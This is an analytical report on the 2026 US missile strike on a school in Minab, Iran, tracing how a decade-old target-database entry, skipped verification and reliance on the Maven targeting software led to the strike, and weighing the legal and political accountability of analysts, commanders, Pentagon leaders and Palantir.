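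The decisions about how to use the software are easier to trace. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, made this point in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, calling them "human decisions". Someone authorised the use of the list after the sample check, and someone lowered the threshold when targets ran short. One of Abraham's sources said he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative when the number of attacks fell. Looking back, he thought it was a serious decision that nobody at a high level had made.

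## How an outdated record led to the strike on a school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in south-eastern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The American target database listed the building as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The building had once been part of a Guard base, but the entry was about a decade out of date.

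The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings, so most of the evidence about the American side comes from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation from September that ran in the Los Angeles Times. Its main sources took part in the Pentagon's inquiry and described small decisions and missed opportunities that added up.

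### From naval base to school

Satellite images are the best evidence about the site. The New York Times (2026) found that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the building and the rest of the base. The watchtowers near the building disappeared and three public entrances opened. The ground was cleared, a sports field was painted on the asphalt and the walls were painted blue and pink. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch, play markings and rows where pupils lined up for assembly.

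The school was also easy to find without satellite imagery. It had a website and was active on social media, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), and it appeared in Iranian business listings.

But the Guard had not left Minab. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a walled compound beside the school with a pharmacy, a gym and, according to Iranian online maps, living quarters for a missile unit about 165 yards from the school. Blasts hit at least five buildings in that compound. The error was harder to notice because most of what the Americans believed about the site was still true. A reviewer who checked only whether the Guard still had a base there would have found that it did. Some of the pupils were children of Guard officers and others were local, according to a later report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026),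 but all were civilians.

| Date | The building | American records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Inside the Guard base | Probably already listed as a Guard facility |
| By 2016 | Behind a fence, with its own entrance | No change |
| 2018 | Painted walls, a football pitch, play markings | No change |
| 2019 | A school | An analyst's remark in a separate system; no change in the target database |
| 2019 to 2026 | A school | Several more reviews; no change |
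| 28 February 2026 | Pupils and teachers inside | Guard facility, on the list for the first day |

### A remark in the wrong system

The first known chance to correct the entry came in 2019. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an intelligence analyst studying possible targets in Iran noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the US military's official database for developing targets, so the remark never reached a commander. Reviewers looked at the building several more times in the following years, but none updated the database.

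Nobody has published the wording of the remark. The article's summary calls it a warning that the site had become a school, but the people the article cites describe only remarks about changes. The difference matters because a new wall would have justified a closer look, whereas identifying the site as a school should have ruled out the strike. Military experts told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that a target identified as a school would have been taken off the list.

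The age of the imagery doesn't fully explain the error either. The pictures used for the strike were seven years old, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That dates them to about 2019, a year after the image with the football pitch and the painted walls. A picture from 2019 would probably have shown a school if it was sharp enough and somebody looked at it closely. The label was older than the pictures. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, cites a CNN report that the data on the neighbouring Guard facility went back more than ten years. So the planners apparently had a newer picture that contradicted the label.

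Albergotti's sources argue in partial defence that the changes were subtle, and that a reviewer who did not compare new photographs with older ones would have had little reason to doubt the label. This is plausible for a wall and a gate, which military bases also have, but less so for a playground.

It is also unclear what the planners thought the building was for. Several accounts describe it as part of a naval facility, but The Washington Post (2026) reports that officials may have mistaken the school for an arms depot. One of its sources recalled "some confusion on why it was on the target list". If the people who reviewed the strike afterwards could not immediately tell why the building was a target, the entry probably included little detail that a reviewer could have checked beforehand.

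### MIDB and MARS

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which produces intelligence for the US armed forces, oversees the official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). MIDB was built in the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it, so when an analyst records a discovery in one of those, somebody has to notice it and enter it again in MIDB.

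The DIA is supposed to replace MIDB with the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), which would automate much of this work, but MARS is years behind schedule. The weakness was well known. GAO had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, and in the mid-2010s some American target data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

With manual updating, an entry stays current only if somebody has a reason to check it, and the DIA had few reasons to check entries on Iran's navy. The New York Times reports that the agency had concentrated on Iranian missiles and on other priorities such as China and North Korea. When planning for the war began, analysts updated the entries for mobile and more threatening targets first, according to CNN's sources. It makes sense to check a missile launcher before any one building, because the launcher can move in an hour, but a building's entry can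 also become outdated when its occupants change.

SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* summarises a July CNN report in which three sources said that the targeting systems had marked some Iranian records as outdated and in need of review, and that senior commanders approved strikes based on such records anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. "It was obviously old info," one source said. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the report. It is unclear whether the school's own entry carried a warning, though the sources' claim makes little sense if it did not.

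### How many old records are wrong

Suppose that 0.5 per cent of the sites in a target database stop being military each year (an invented rate), and that nobody updates their entries. After seven years:

Share of entries still correct: 0.995⁷ ≈ 0.966

Wrong entries among 1,000: 1,000 × (1 − 0.966) ≈ 34

Even at this rate, a tenth of the one in the warehouse example, about 34 places on the list would no longer be military. With ten-year-old entries there would be about 49, and with twenty-year-old entries about 95. The real list would have been more mixed because analysts had refreshed some entries. Also, most sites that stop being military do not become schools.

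Each seven-year-old entry in this example has a 96.6 per cent chance of being correct, so an officer who approves targets one at a time has good reason to be fairly confident in each. But the chance that all 1,000 are correct is practically zero, so the approved list almost certainly contains mistakes. This may help explain why, as The New Indian Express reported in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, confidence in the site's military label remained high as the target passed from one reviewer to the next.

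To find the 34, somebody has to look at recent pictures of all 1,000 sites. At an hour per site (another invented figure), that would take 1,000 hours, which about 42 analysts could complete in three eight-hour days. The New York Times reports that the DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery, have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at military commands. Those analysts had other work, and a difficult site might take more than an hour. Even so, they could probably have checked the fixed targets, especially if they had started some weeks before the war.

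### A thousand targets in a day

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Airwars, a British group that monitors air strikes, found that far more sites were targeted in the first days of the war than in any recent American or Israeli campaign, as The Intercept (2026) reports. Officials told Bloomberg that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. Talks with Iran collapsed shortly before the attack, leaving only days to assess and approve the target list.

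Software made this pace possible. The Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that Palantir makes for the Pentagon, cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes, including judging how well proposed targets fitted the operation's aims. That figure is for preparing lists, so it doesn't show how long officers spent checking each building. Nobody has said how long anyone spent on the school.

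The urgency also differed from that of the Patriot crews, who believed that missiles were about to hit them. The United States chose when to attack Iran, and the building had been in the database for years and could not move. Surprise was a military advantage because the planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, which explains why some targets had to be hit on the first day. It is a weaker reason for including a fixed site based on old information, unless planners had grounds to think that this building mattered in the first hours.

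Target vetting, the step in the American process that tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, is optional. Centcom, the military command responsible for the Middle East, reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for vetting. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the founding director of Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI programme, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a "moribund" career, neglected during two decades of counterterrorism, and recalled that as early as 2017 he could hardly find people for the jobs.

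Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had meanwhile dismantled most of the civilian-harm programme that the Pentagon created after the Kabul strike. Cuts reduced its staff from about 200 to fewer than 20, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that Centcom later refilled a handful of the posts during operations in Iran.

No member of the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to keep the team out of planning. The team's review was routine but had never been compulsory, and the officials did not know whether it would have exposed the mistake. It might well have, because the team's job included mapping the civilians and civilian buildings around a target, and this school had a website. But if each site took an hour, the full team of ten would need two and a half working weeks to review 1,000 targets. The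 team could therefore have caught the error only if it had joined the planning early or had concentrated on sites in towns.

### Maven, image recognition and Claude

Much of the public argument about "AI" at Minab runs together three kinds of software.

| Software | What it reportedly does | What is unknown about Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Smart System | Combines more than 150 data inputs, ranks targets and suggests weapons | Whether users could see the age of the entry, and why the site ranked as a first-day target |
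| Image recognition | Identifies objects in images and detects changes between them | Whether anyone ran it on pictures of the school |
| Claude | Scans and summarises documents; accounts differ about ranking targets | Whether it processed anything about the site |

Maven's role is the best documented. Staff loaded the Minab site into it, still labelled as a Guard facility, along with other potential targets, and the site appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Bloomberg does not explain how much of that recommendation came from a ranking algorithm and how much from the planners who set the priorities. The Guard's navy was already high on Centcom's list, so a ranking that worked correctly could still have put the site forward because of the wrong label.

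The image-recognition software could have compared old and new satellite pictures and pointed out the new walls. According to Albergotti's sources, however, people usually requested this comparison only after noticing something odd. It is unclear whether anyone requested it in this case. This practice offers little protection against an outdated entry that arouses no suspicion. Maven's accuracy in identifying objects, which Military Times puts at roughly 60 per cent, has little bearing on Minab, because recognising an object in an image is a different task from working out what a building is for, and the software may never have examined this building.

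Claude is a large language model, a program that reads and writes text, made by Anthropic. Albergotti describes it as a tool within Maven for summarising documents. Military Times reports that it ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. According to The Decoder, it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude does not create targets directly but helps identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. These descriptions may partly reflect different uses of the same model. None includes evidence that Claude selected the school or produced text about it.

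### Whether people or software were to blame

In March, officials told the New York Times that they thought the error was human and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. A week later, Albergotti reported that the blame lay with the thousands of people who gather intelligence and compile target lists in peacetime. In September, Bloomberg's sources listed overreliance on AI among the causes. They said some people at Centcom had expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this, and Palantir denies that its software was at fault.

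The March and September accounts are mostly compatible. In both, people created the entry, failed to correct it and approved the strike, and neither account says that a machine found the school. Overreliance on software is also a human error. An officer who assumes that the software has checked for old entries has less reason to check for them, so they may go unchecked if the software doesn't do this. The September reporting explains how the human failure described in March could have gone unnoticed through so many reviews.

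The two accounts disagree more about what the software did. Albergotti's sources said that AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets, whereas the Guard compound would have been on a list people had compiled over decades. Bloomberg's sources place Maven at the centre of the process, between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews. Both can be right if people put the site on the list and Maven helped move it to the first day of strikes, but in that case it was premature to clear the software of blame in March. Software can catch a stale entry only by comparing it with a newer source, and there is no evidence that anyone had set Maven up to do this before the strike. This weakens the view of Albergotti's sources that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake.

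Bloomberg's September account deserves more weight on what happened inside Centcom because its sources worked on the investigation. Albergotti was writing less than three weeks after the strike and relied on former military officials and people who knew about parts of the campaign. Investigators may still have an interest in spreading the blame, and their report is not available to compare with what they told Bloomberg.

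If the databases displayed warnings about old records, as CNN reported, it is strange that people were relying on Maven to provide them. Perhaps the warnings did not carry over into Maven, or perhaps the commanders who set them aside were not the people who trusted the software. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because a new warning in Maven would help people who had never seen one but would do little to stop a commander who had read the warning and decided to go ahead.

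How much Maven contributed also depends on what would have happened without it. The planners might have used the same bad entry and hit the same sites over several days. Or they might have been unable to prepare 1,000 targets in time, and might have put off striking an unremarkable building on the edge of a base until somebody had looked at a new photograph. Nobody has published evidence that shows which would have happened.

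### Changes to Maven and to targeting procedures

Since the strike, Centcom, Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office have made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises a September Bloomberg report. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more publicly available information and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks had already caught some anomalies.

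These changes address the failure at Minab fairly directly, since a website or a map listing is the kind of independent source that the planners lacked. But there are no published figures for how many bad entries the checks find or how often they raise false alarms. Suppose, again using invented rates, that the software flags 90 per cent of the 34 wrong entries in the earlier example of 1,000, and 10 per cent of the correct ones. It would produce about 31 justified flags and 97 false alarms, and miss about three bad entries. Analysts would then have about 128 sites to examine instead of 1,000, which is a great improvement if they have time. If they do not, a commander in a hurry could dismiss these flags as easily as the warnings in CNN's report.

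Maven still cannot correct the official database. If it detects that a building has become a school, somebody has to enter the change in MIDB or MARS. Otherwise, the next planner who uses the database without Maven will find the old label. The analyst's remark was lost in 2019 for much the same reason. A working connection between the systems would fix this, but MARS is still incomplete.

Some targeting experts hope that more AI will reduce mistakes, for instance by automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars of the first American experiments with military AI in Somalia, found no evidence that the technology had reduced harm to civilians, and found that harm had increased when it was introduced. The timing does not prove that the software caused the increase, and those early tools were not designed to look for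 outdated records. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that faster or more automated targeting will be safer.

### Conflicting figures and an unpublished inquiry

The number of deaths remains uncertain. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers. Amnesty International counted 156 people, including 120 children. Bloomberg's September account gives similar figures of more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, though its June report had put the total at nearly 200. Military Times gives 168 as the minimum for everyone killed, not just children, so reports may have used the same number for two different groups. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quotes an Iranian-American journalist who objected in March that every figure came from the Iranian government. Amnesty's lower count partly addresses her objection, and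 all of these estimates put the total above 150.

Accounts of the attack also differ. Early reports generally described one Tomahawk missile, while Bloomberg's sources said that two hit the building and its grounds. A photograph caption in the Fox News article mentions two strikes about 40 minutes apart. If that interval is right and both strikes hit the school, people might have been rescuing the wounded when the second missile arrived. But the New York Times found that the neighbouring base was hit again within about two hours of the first strikes, and witnesses could have confused an explosion there with one at the school. Sources agree more closely on the date of the separation, and all place it long before the war. The New York Times and Amnesty date it between 2013 and 2016, and Bloomberg reported that the construction was finished by 2017.

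Reuters first reported on 5 March that an internal inquiry had found US forces were likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On 13 March, Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Centcom and promised to share the truth. The investigator submitted the report in April. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that the military had delayed an intelligence review related to the strike. By September, officials said the main report had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon still called the investigation ongoing.

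In October, Hegseth's advisers told some Pentagon staff that they planned to withhold the report until at least after the midterm elections of 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. By mid-November there was no sign that the Pentagon had published it. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, but the 30 days would not start while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is unfinished.

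## Who answers for the Minab strike

The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for hitting the school. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American forces had done it, according to the Bloomberg investigation in the Los Angeles Times. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that on 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, conceded that the military's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Trump at first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawk missiles. In June he said nobody had attacked a girls' school on purpose, and in July he told Fox News he doubted anyone could ever say what had happened.

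Trump's June remark comes closest to a legal defence, because it amounts to claiming that the strike was a mistake. A mistake can clear a person of a war crime, but the state may still have broken the law, or an officer may still face a court-martial. In *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, Trumbull (2026) considers the law of war poorly suited to giving the public quick clarity after an attack that kills civilians. Such clarity is difficult at Minab partly because several rules apply to the same error, each with its own test.

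### Honest mistakes and the duty to verify

Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaches the duty of distinction. Joseph Orenstein, in his March analysis for Just Security, reads the duty as requiring that the target actually be a military objective, whatever anyone believed. On that reading, the strike was unlawful because the building was a school. On the American reading, a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is a military objective satisfies the duty.

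The American reading has some support in Additional Protocol I, which requires armies to "direct" their operations only against military objectives. People can direct an attack only at what they think is there. Britain and several other states also declared, when they joined the Protocol, that commanders have to base their decisions on the information reasonably available to them at the time. The objection is that if a reasonable mistake means there was no breach, a state that destroys a school in this way owes the families nothing under this rule, although they had no part in the mistake.

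The disagreement matters only if the belief was reasonable, because an honest but careless belief does not make an attack lawful on either reading. The separate duty to verify concerns what the attacker did before the strike, regardless of what the missile hit.

| | The building is military | The building is civilian |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker made every feasible check | No breach | A breach on the objective reading, but not on the American one if the belief was reasonable |
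| The attacker skipped feasible checks | A breach of the duty to verify | A breach of the duty to verify, and almost certainly of distinction too |

The bottom left-hand case rarely comes to light, because people seldom investigate a strike that destroyed a real ammunition store. But it shows why investigators can find a breach at Minab without settling the argument about mistakes. They only have to decide whether the planners could feasibly have done more.

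Orenstein thinks the planners could have known that the site had become a school, because it was fixed, American sensors could observe it, and unclassified satellite pictures showed the change. Prospect's *The US guided missile attack on a school in Minab* (2026) adds that the planners reportedly selected 13 structures, 12 inside the Guard compound plus the school. The school was therefore a target itself rather than a building hit by a stray missile. Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded within two weeks that the strike was a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

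The United States set the timetable, so it could have left an unchecked building until the second week. This weakens the best defence, which is that the planners had only days to approve a very long list of targets.

The United States may have acted unreasonably even if every officer involved behaved sensibly with the information on the screen. A targeting officer can use only the information within reach, and the remark an analyst made in 2019 was in a system that did not feed the target database. But a state acts through all its officials, including that analyst, so it is hard for the United States to argue that it could not have known what the analyst had recorded.

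Orenstein, following early reports, counts three missile impacts, while the officials who spoke to Bloomberg counted two. In Orenstein's account, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first explosion and called their parents, and the second missile hit that room. If anyone in the chain of command could see the result of the first impact before launching again, the duty of constant care required them to look. If the crew had programmed all the missiles together, planners had already given up the chance to check between launches, and investigators would need to ask why.

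### Intent, recklessness and negligence

Individual guilt for a war crime depends on what a particular person knew and wanted. Four states of mind are possible at Minab.

| State of mind | What it would mean at Minab | Enough under the Rome Statute? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Someone chose the building because it was a school | Yes |
| Knowledge | Someone knew it was a school and approved the strike anyway | Yes |
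| Recklessness | Someone realised that the entry might well be wrong and approved the strike without checking | Disputed |
| Negligence | Someone never thought about the age of the entry, but should have | No |

Under Article 30 of the Statute, a person is criminally responsible only if they commit the crime with intent and knowledge, unless another provision sets a different standard. A person intends an act if they mean to do it, and intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Knowledge means awareness that a circumstance exists or that a consequence will occur.

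The launch was plainly intentional, but it is harder to show the required state of mind about the circumstance that the building was a school. Article 30 refers to awareness that a circumstance *exists*, and a commander who thinks a building might no longer be military is aware only of a possibility. This wording is the main argument against including recklessness. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact removes guilt if it means the person lacked the required state of mind. The mistake need not be reasonable, so a foolish but sincere belief that the school was a barracks would be a defence.

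Courts have not always agreed on whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. In 2007, early in the case against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, judges at the International Criminal Court accepted that Article 30 could cover a person who foresees a result as possible and accepts it. Civil-law lawyers call this *dolus eventualis*, and it is close to recklessness. In 2009 other judges at the court rejected that reading in the case against Jean-Pierre Bemba, and the court has since required something near certainty. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had taken a broader view in 2003, when it interpreted the word "wilfully" in a different text, Additional Protocol I. In the case of Stanislav Galić, a general who had besieged Sarajevo, it held that attacking civilians wilfully includes attacking them recklessly.

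Who answers for the strike depends partly on which body of law applies. Orenstein says a war crime must be wilful, but interprets wilfulness mainly through Article 30. He thinks a prosecution for intentionally attacking a civilian object is unlikely to succeed, because nobody in the targeting process appears to have known that the building was a school. Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, argues that the attack may still be criminal if it resulted from recklessness. The two disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because a person can be reckless without knowing that the building is a school.

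The United States has its own statute, the War Crimes Act. Gabor Rona, a law professor and former legal adviser to the Red Cross, said in WKNO's *Who is held accountable if a war crime is committed in Iran?* (2026) that under US law even a mistaken attack can be a war crime if the attacker did not exercise due diligence. That goes further than Orenstein's reading. He describes a law against murder, mutilation and intentionally causing great bodily harm, with exceptions for collateral damage and lawful attacks. The exceptions might not protect anyone here, since the missiles hit the building they were aimed at and a failure to verify would make the attack unlawful. But a prosecutor would still have to prove intent to kill protected people, which carelessness alone would not establish. Rona did not explain in the interview how he would overcome this problem.

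### The UN mission's finding

The UN Human Rights Council created the mission in 2022 to investigate Iran, and the lawyer Sara Hossain chairs it. In its report, published on 17 September 2026, the mission also accuses the Iranian authorities of crimes against humanity against protesters, so it is hard to dismiss it as an advocate for the Iranian government. According to Shalev, the mission wrote to the US government three times about the strikes and received no reply.

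The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed "the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack". Its main reasoning, quoted in Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran*, was that the failure to update the databases and verify the target "went beyond mere negligence", because the United States directed the strikes at the school "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". Savage Minds' *School Deaths and Narco Killings* quotes the mission calling this state of mind "recklessness (dolus eventualis)". The mission also found breaches of the principles of distinction and precaution.

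As evidence of awareness, the mission cited the old data, the missing verification, and public statements by Trump and Hegseth suggesting they gave civilian protection a low priority. Hegseth had said the war would be free of "stupid rules of engagement", a remark two retired military lawyers discussed on WBUR's *Is the U.S. fighting a war without rules?* (2026).

The old data and the missing check are fairly good evidence of negligence, but they cannot distinguish it from recklessness, since a planner who never noticed the date of the entry would leave the same evidence as one who noticed it and went ahead. The school was hit in the opening hours of the war, before Hegseth made his remark, so the remark cannot have influenced the strike, though it may reveal an attitude that already existed. His earlier cuts to the civilian-harm teams are better evidence, because they show that he decided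 to remove a safeguard whose purpose he almost certainly knew.

In July, CNN reported that commanders had approved strikes despite warnings that some records were out of date. That report would help the mission's case more than any speech. But commanders could have been warned that a record was old without being warned that the building was a school. Orenstein wrote before the report appeared, and he left open the possibility that evidence of a specific warning would change his view of the commanders.

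Soon after the strike, Amnesty International USA had set out a narrower test for recklessness. It called the strike a shameful intelligence failure "at best", and said it would be a reckless and indiscriminate attack if the military had known about the school next to the Guard compound and attacked without taking all feasible precautions. That test requires someone to have known about the school, whereas the mission requires only awareness that the building might be civilian, which is easier to prove but more open to challenge.

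The word "indiscriminate" is also an awkward description of the Minab strike. The Protocol applies it to attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, and to weapons that cannot be aimed at one or whose effects cannot be limited. The usual example is shelling a whole town. At Minab, accurate missiles hit the chosen building. The mission's label fits the first part of the definition if a school that planners mistook for a base is not a "specific military objective". On that reading, however, almost any attack on a misidentified building would be indiscriminate. The label better fits the mission's other case, a strike in the city of Lamerd with missiles that scatter tungsten pellets over a wide area. Centcom denies launching any strike into Lamerd that day.

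The Rome Statute contains no general crime of indiscriminate attack. Its closest provisions cover intentional attacks on civilians or civilian objects, and attacks launched knowing that the harm to civilians will be clearly excessive. The mission's finding therefore has to rest on customary law, where there is a better argument that recklessness is enough for guilt but the limits of the crime are less clear.

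The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report, says the mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. If true, this would change the analysis, because the planners' target would have been a person whose presence they needed to confirm that morning, and the strike would resemble the one in Kabul. But this claim does not match the officials' accounts of an uncorrected label on a building, and without a second source it deserves little weight.

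### How much risk is "substantial"

There is no agreed number for what the mission calls a "substantial risk". In the last section's example, which used invented rates, about 34 of 1,000 seven-year-old entries were wrong, so an officer approving any one of the 1,000 would have faced a 3.4 per cent risk that the site was no longer military. Lawyers generally judge a risk by what a person gained by taking it and how easily they could have reduced it. A 3.4 per cent risk would be small in most walks of life, but here it is a risk of bombing civilians, and spending an hour with a recent photograph takes little effort by comparison.

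A commander who approves the whole list, by contrast, can be almost sure that he is ordering an attack on at least one place that is no longer military. A prosecutor could argue that this satisfies even the strict version of Article 30, because a mistake of this kind "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

The argument is clever but probably goes too far. The crime consists of directing an attack at a particular civilian object, and the commander does not know which entry is wrong. If knowing that some entry was wrong were enough, every large air campaign would be criminal, because even a carefully checked list of several thousand targets will contain a mistake. The argument is much better at showing recklessness. A commander who knows that a list contains dozens of bad entries, and that checking would find most of them, cannot plausibly say that he was unaware of the risk. Prosecutors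 would still have to prove that he knew how old the entries were.

### Why the finding would be hard to prove in court

The mission wrote that "the United States" was aware of the risk. That may be enough for a finding about a state, but a court convicts individuals. The analyst who noticed the changes did not approve the strike, and the commander who approved it may never have heard about the changes. A prosecutor cannot combine the analyst's knowledge with the commander's decision to prove either of them guilty.

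A criminal court also needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, whereas the mission needed only reasonable grounds to believe that a crime had occurred. When the evidence of a person's state of mind is circumstantial, guilt has to be the only reasonable conclusion. Another reasonable conclusion at Minab is that officers approved the entry because they thought somebody else, or the software, had already checked it. Bloomberg's reporting supports that explanation.

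Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, found the mission's case against Iran convincing but thought the report could have said more to make a convincing case against the United States. His criticism carries some weight because in April he had taken a broad view of criminal liability. In November, *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) began a two-part examination of the strike's legality and American accountability.

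The mission's conclusion about a breach of the law is therefore much better supported than its conclusion about a crime. Public evidence makes recklessness plausible, especially if CNN's sources are right, but does not identify anyone who was reckless. The documents that might identify such a person are in the Pentagon's unpublished report.

It is also unclear which court would hear a case. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the Rome Statute, so the International Criminal Court could act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto, referred the case. If the United States prosecuted under the War Crimes Act, Hegseth, as secretary of defence, and the secretary of state could give the Justice Department their views.

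### Analysts, targeting officers and lawyers

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that some American intelligence analysts noticed the site had changed. The most is known about the analyst who recorded the changes in 2019. That analyst controlled only the remark they entered, and the tool they used did not pass it on. Unless their job included correcting the official database, they did little that would merit punishment, and a penalty would teach other analysts that it is safer not to record what they notice.

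The Defense Intelligence Agency had more control. It ran the database, set the priorities for reviewing entries and had known for years that the system depended on manual updates. Its managers could face administrative penalties like those the CIA imposed after the Belgrade bombing, or have to explain to Congress why the replacement was so late. Holding them criminally responsible would be harder, because maintaining a poor database is very different from deciding to attack a building. They also had reasons to put Iran's missiles ahead of an old naval compound, even if those reasons look bad now.

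Centcom's targeting officers turned the entry into coordinates, reportedly without checking it against current imagery. Orenstein thinks dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the military code, is the most realistic charge. It doesn't require intent to hit a school. He thinks a court-martial could follow if investigators can tie the failure to update or check the data to a particular service member.

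That condition may be difficult to meet. American doctrine requires current target data, but neither formal vetting nor the civilian-harm team's review was compulsory. An officer can say that nobody ordered either step. A prosecutor would answer that the officer still had a general duty to use current data, by whatever means. Much would then depend on job descriptions and written orders, which are not public.

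Some officers may also say they expected Maven to catch old entries. This would help against a charge of wilful dereliction, since someone who thinks a check has happened has not deliberately skipped it. It would not necessarily defeat a charge of negligence, which would depend on whether the expectation was reasonable, and therefore on what they had been taught about the software. If their superiors had encouraged the belief, those superiors would bear more of the blame.

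Military lawyers advise on targets but do not decide. Nothing published suggests that any lawyer knew the building was a school. A lawyer who saw "Guard facility" and no date had little reason to object, which Orenstein takes as a sign of systemic failure. But a lawyer doesn't need to be an imagery expert to ask how old the information is. If a lawyer saw an old date or a warning and approved the target without raising it, professional discipline would be reasonable.

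### Commanders

Commanders had the power to leave the site off the first day's target list. The public evidence of what they knew comes mainly from CNN's July report. No published account links a named commander to a warning about the school.

The Rome Statute can hold a superior responsible for crimes committed by subordinates. Orenstein doubts that this would work at Minab, arguing that a commander must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. But Article 28 sets that test for civilian superiors, and requires only that military commanders knew or "should have known". The lower standard doesn't help much, because a subordinate must first have committed a crime. If none of the commander's subordinates had the necessary state of mind, the commander is not liable under this rule, however poorly they were supervised.

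Officers could still be charged with dereliction of duty or lose their commands, and neither requires a war crime. The Navy removed the captain of the Gettysburg within weeks of the friendly-fire incident, well before it published any findings. According to Prospect, the Minab inquiry became what the Army calls a 15-6 investigation, which can lead to disciplinary sanctions. Cooper ordered the investigation, although his own command had carried out the attack. The investigating general came from outside Centcom, which reduces the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. UN human-rights officials have called for an independent inquiry.

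### Political leaders

Trump's administration demanded an overwhelming assault, which shortened the planning, and Hegseth dismantled most of the teams that might have asked about the school. No public evidence indicates that Trump or Hegseth knew the building was on the target list. Their decisions affected the chance of an error somewhere, and criminal law is poorly suited to that kind of responsibility. Article 92 does not apply to Hegseth because he is a civilian.

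Political accountability fits them better. Savage Minds reports that Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, filed eight articles of impeachment against Hegseth. One accuses him of ignoring laws meant to reduce civilian casualties, and the filing cites the school. The House was due to vote on 17 September, the day the UN report came out, but Speaker Mike Johnson and other Republican leaders cancelled that day's proceedings, which delayed the vote until after the November elections.

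Voters and members of Congress need to know what happened before they can judge it, and Hegseth has a conflict of interest in telling them. His department holds the investigation's report, and the officials who described it to Bloomberg listed his cuts among the causes. His advisers reportedly planned to withhold the report until after the elections, which would have left people to vote without that evidence.

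### Palantir

Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts told Bloomberg that the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the information put into Maven. They added that people who use such tools often come to expect things that are not in the contract.

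Palantir has a strong case about the data, because it did not write the entry and a company that supplies planning software cannot be expected to know what every building in Iran is for. The second half of its statement is more debatable. Maven ranked the site among the first day's targets, and some of its users thought it also checked the underlying intelligence. Palantir's contract settles what it owed the Pentagon, but not what it should have told users if it knew they were relying on a check that did not exist.

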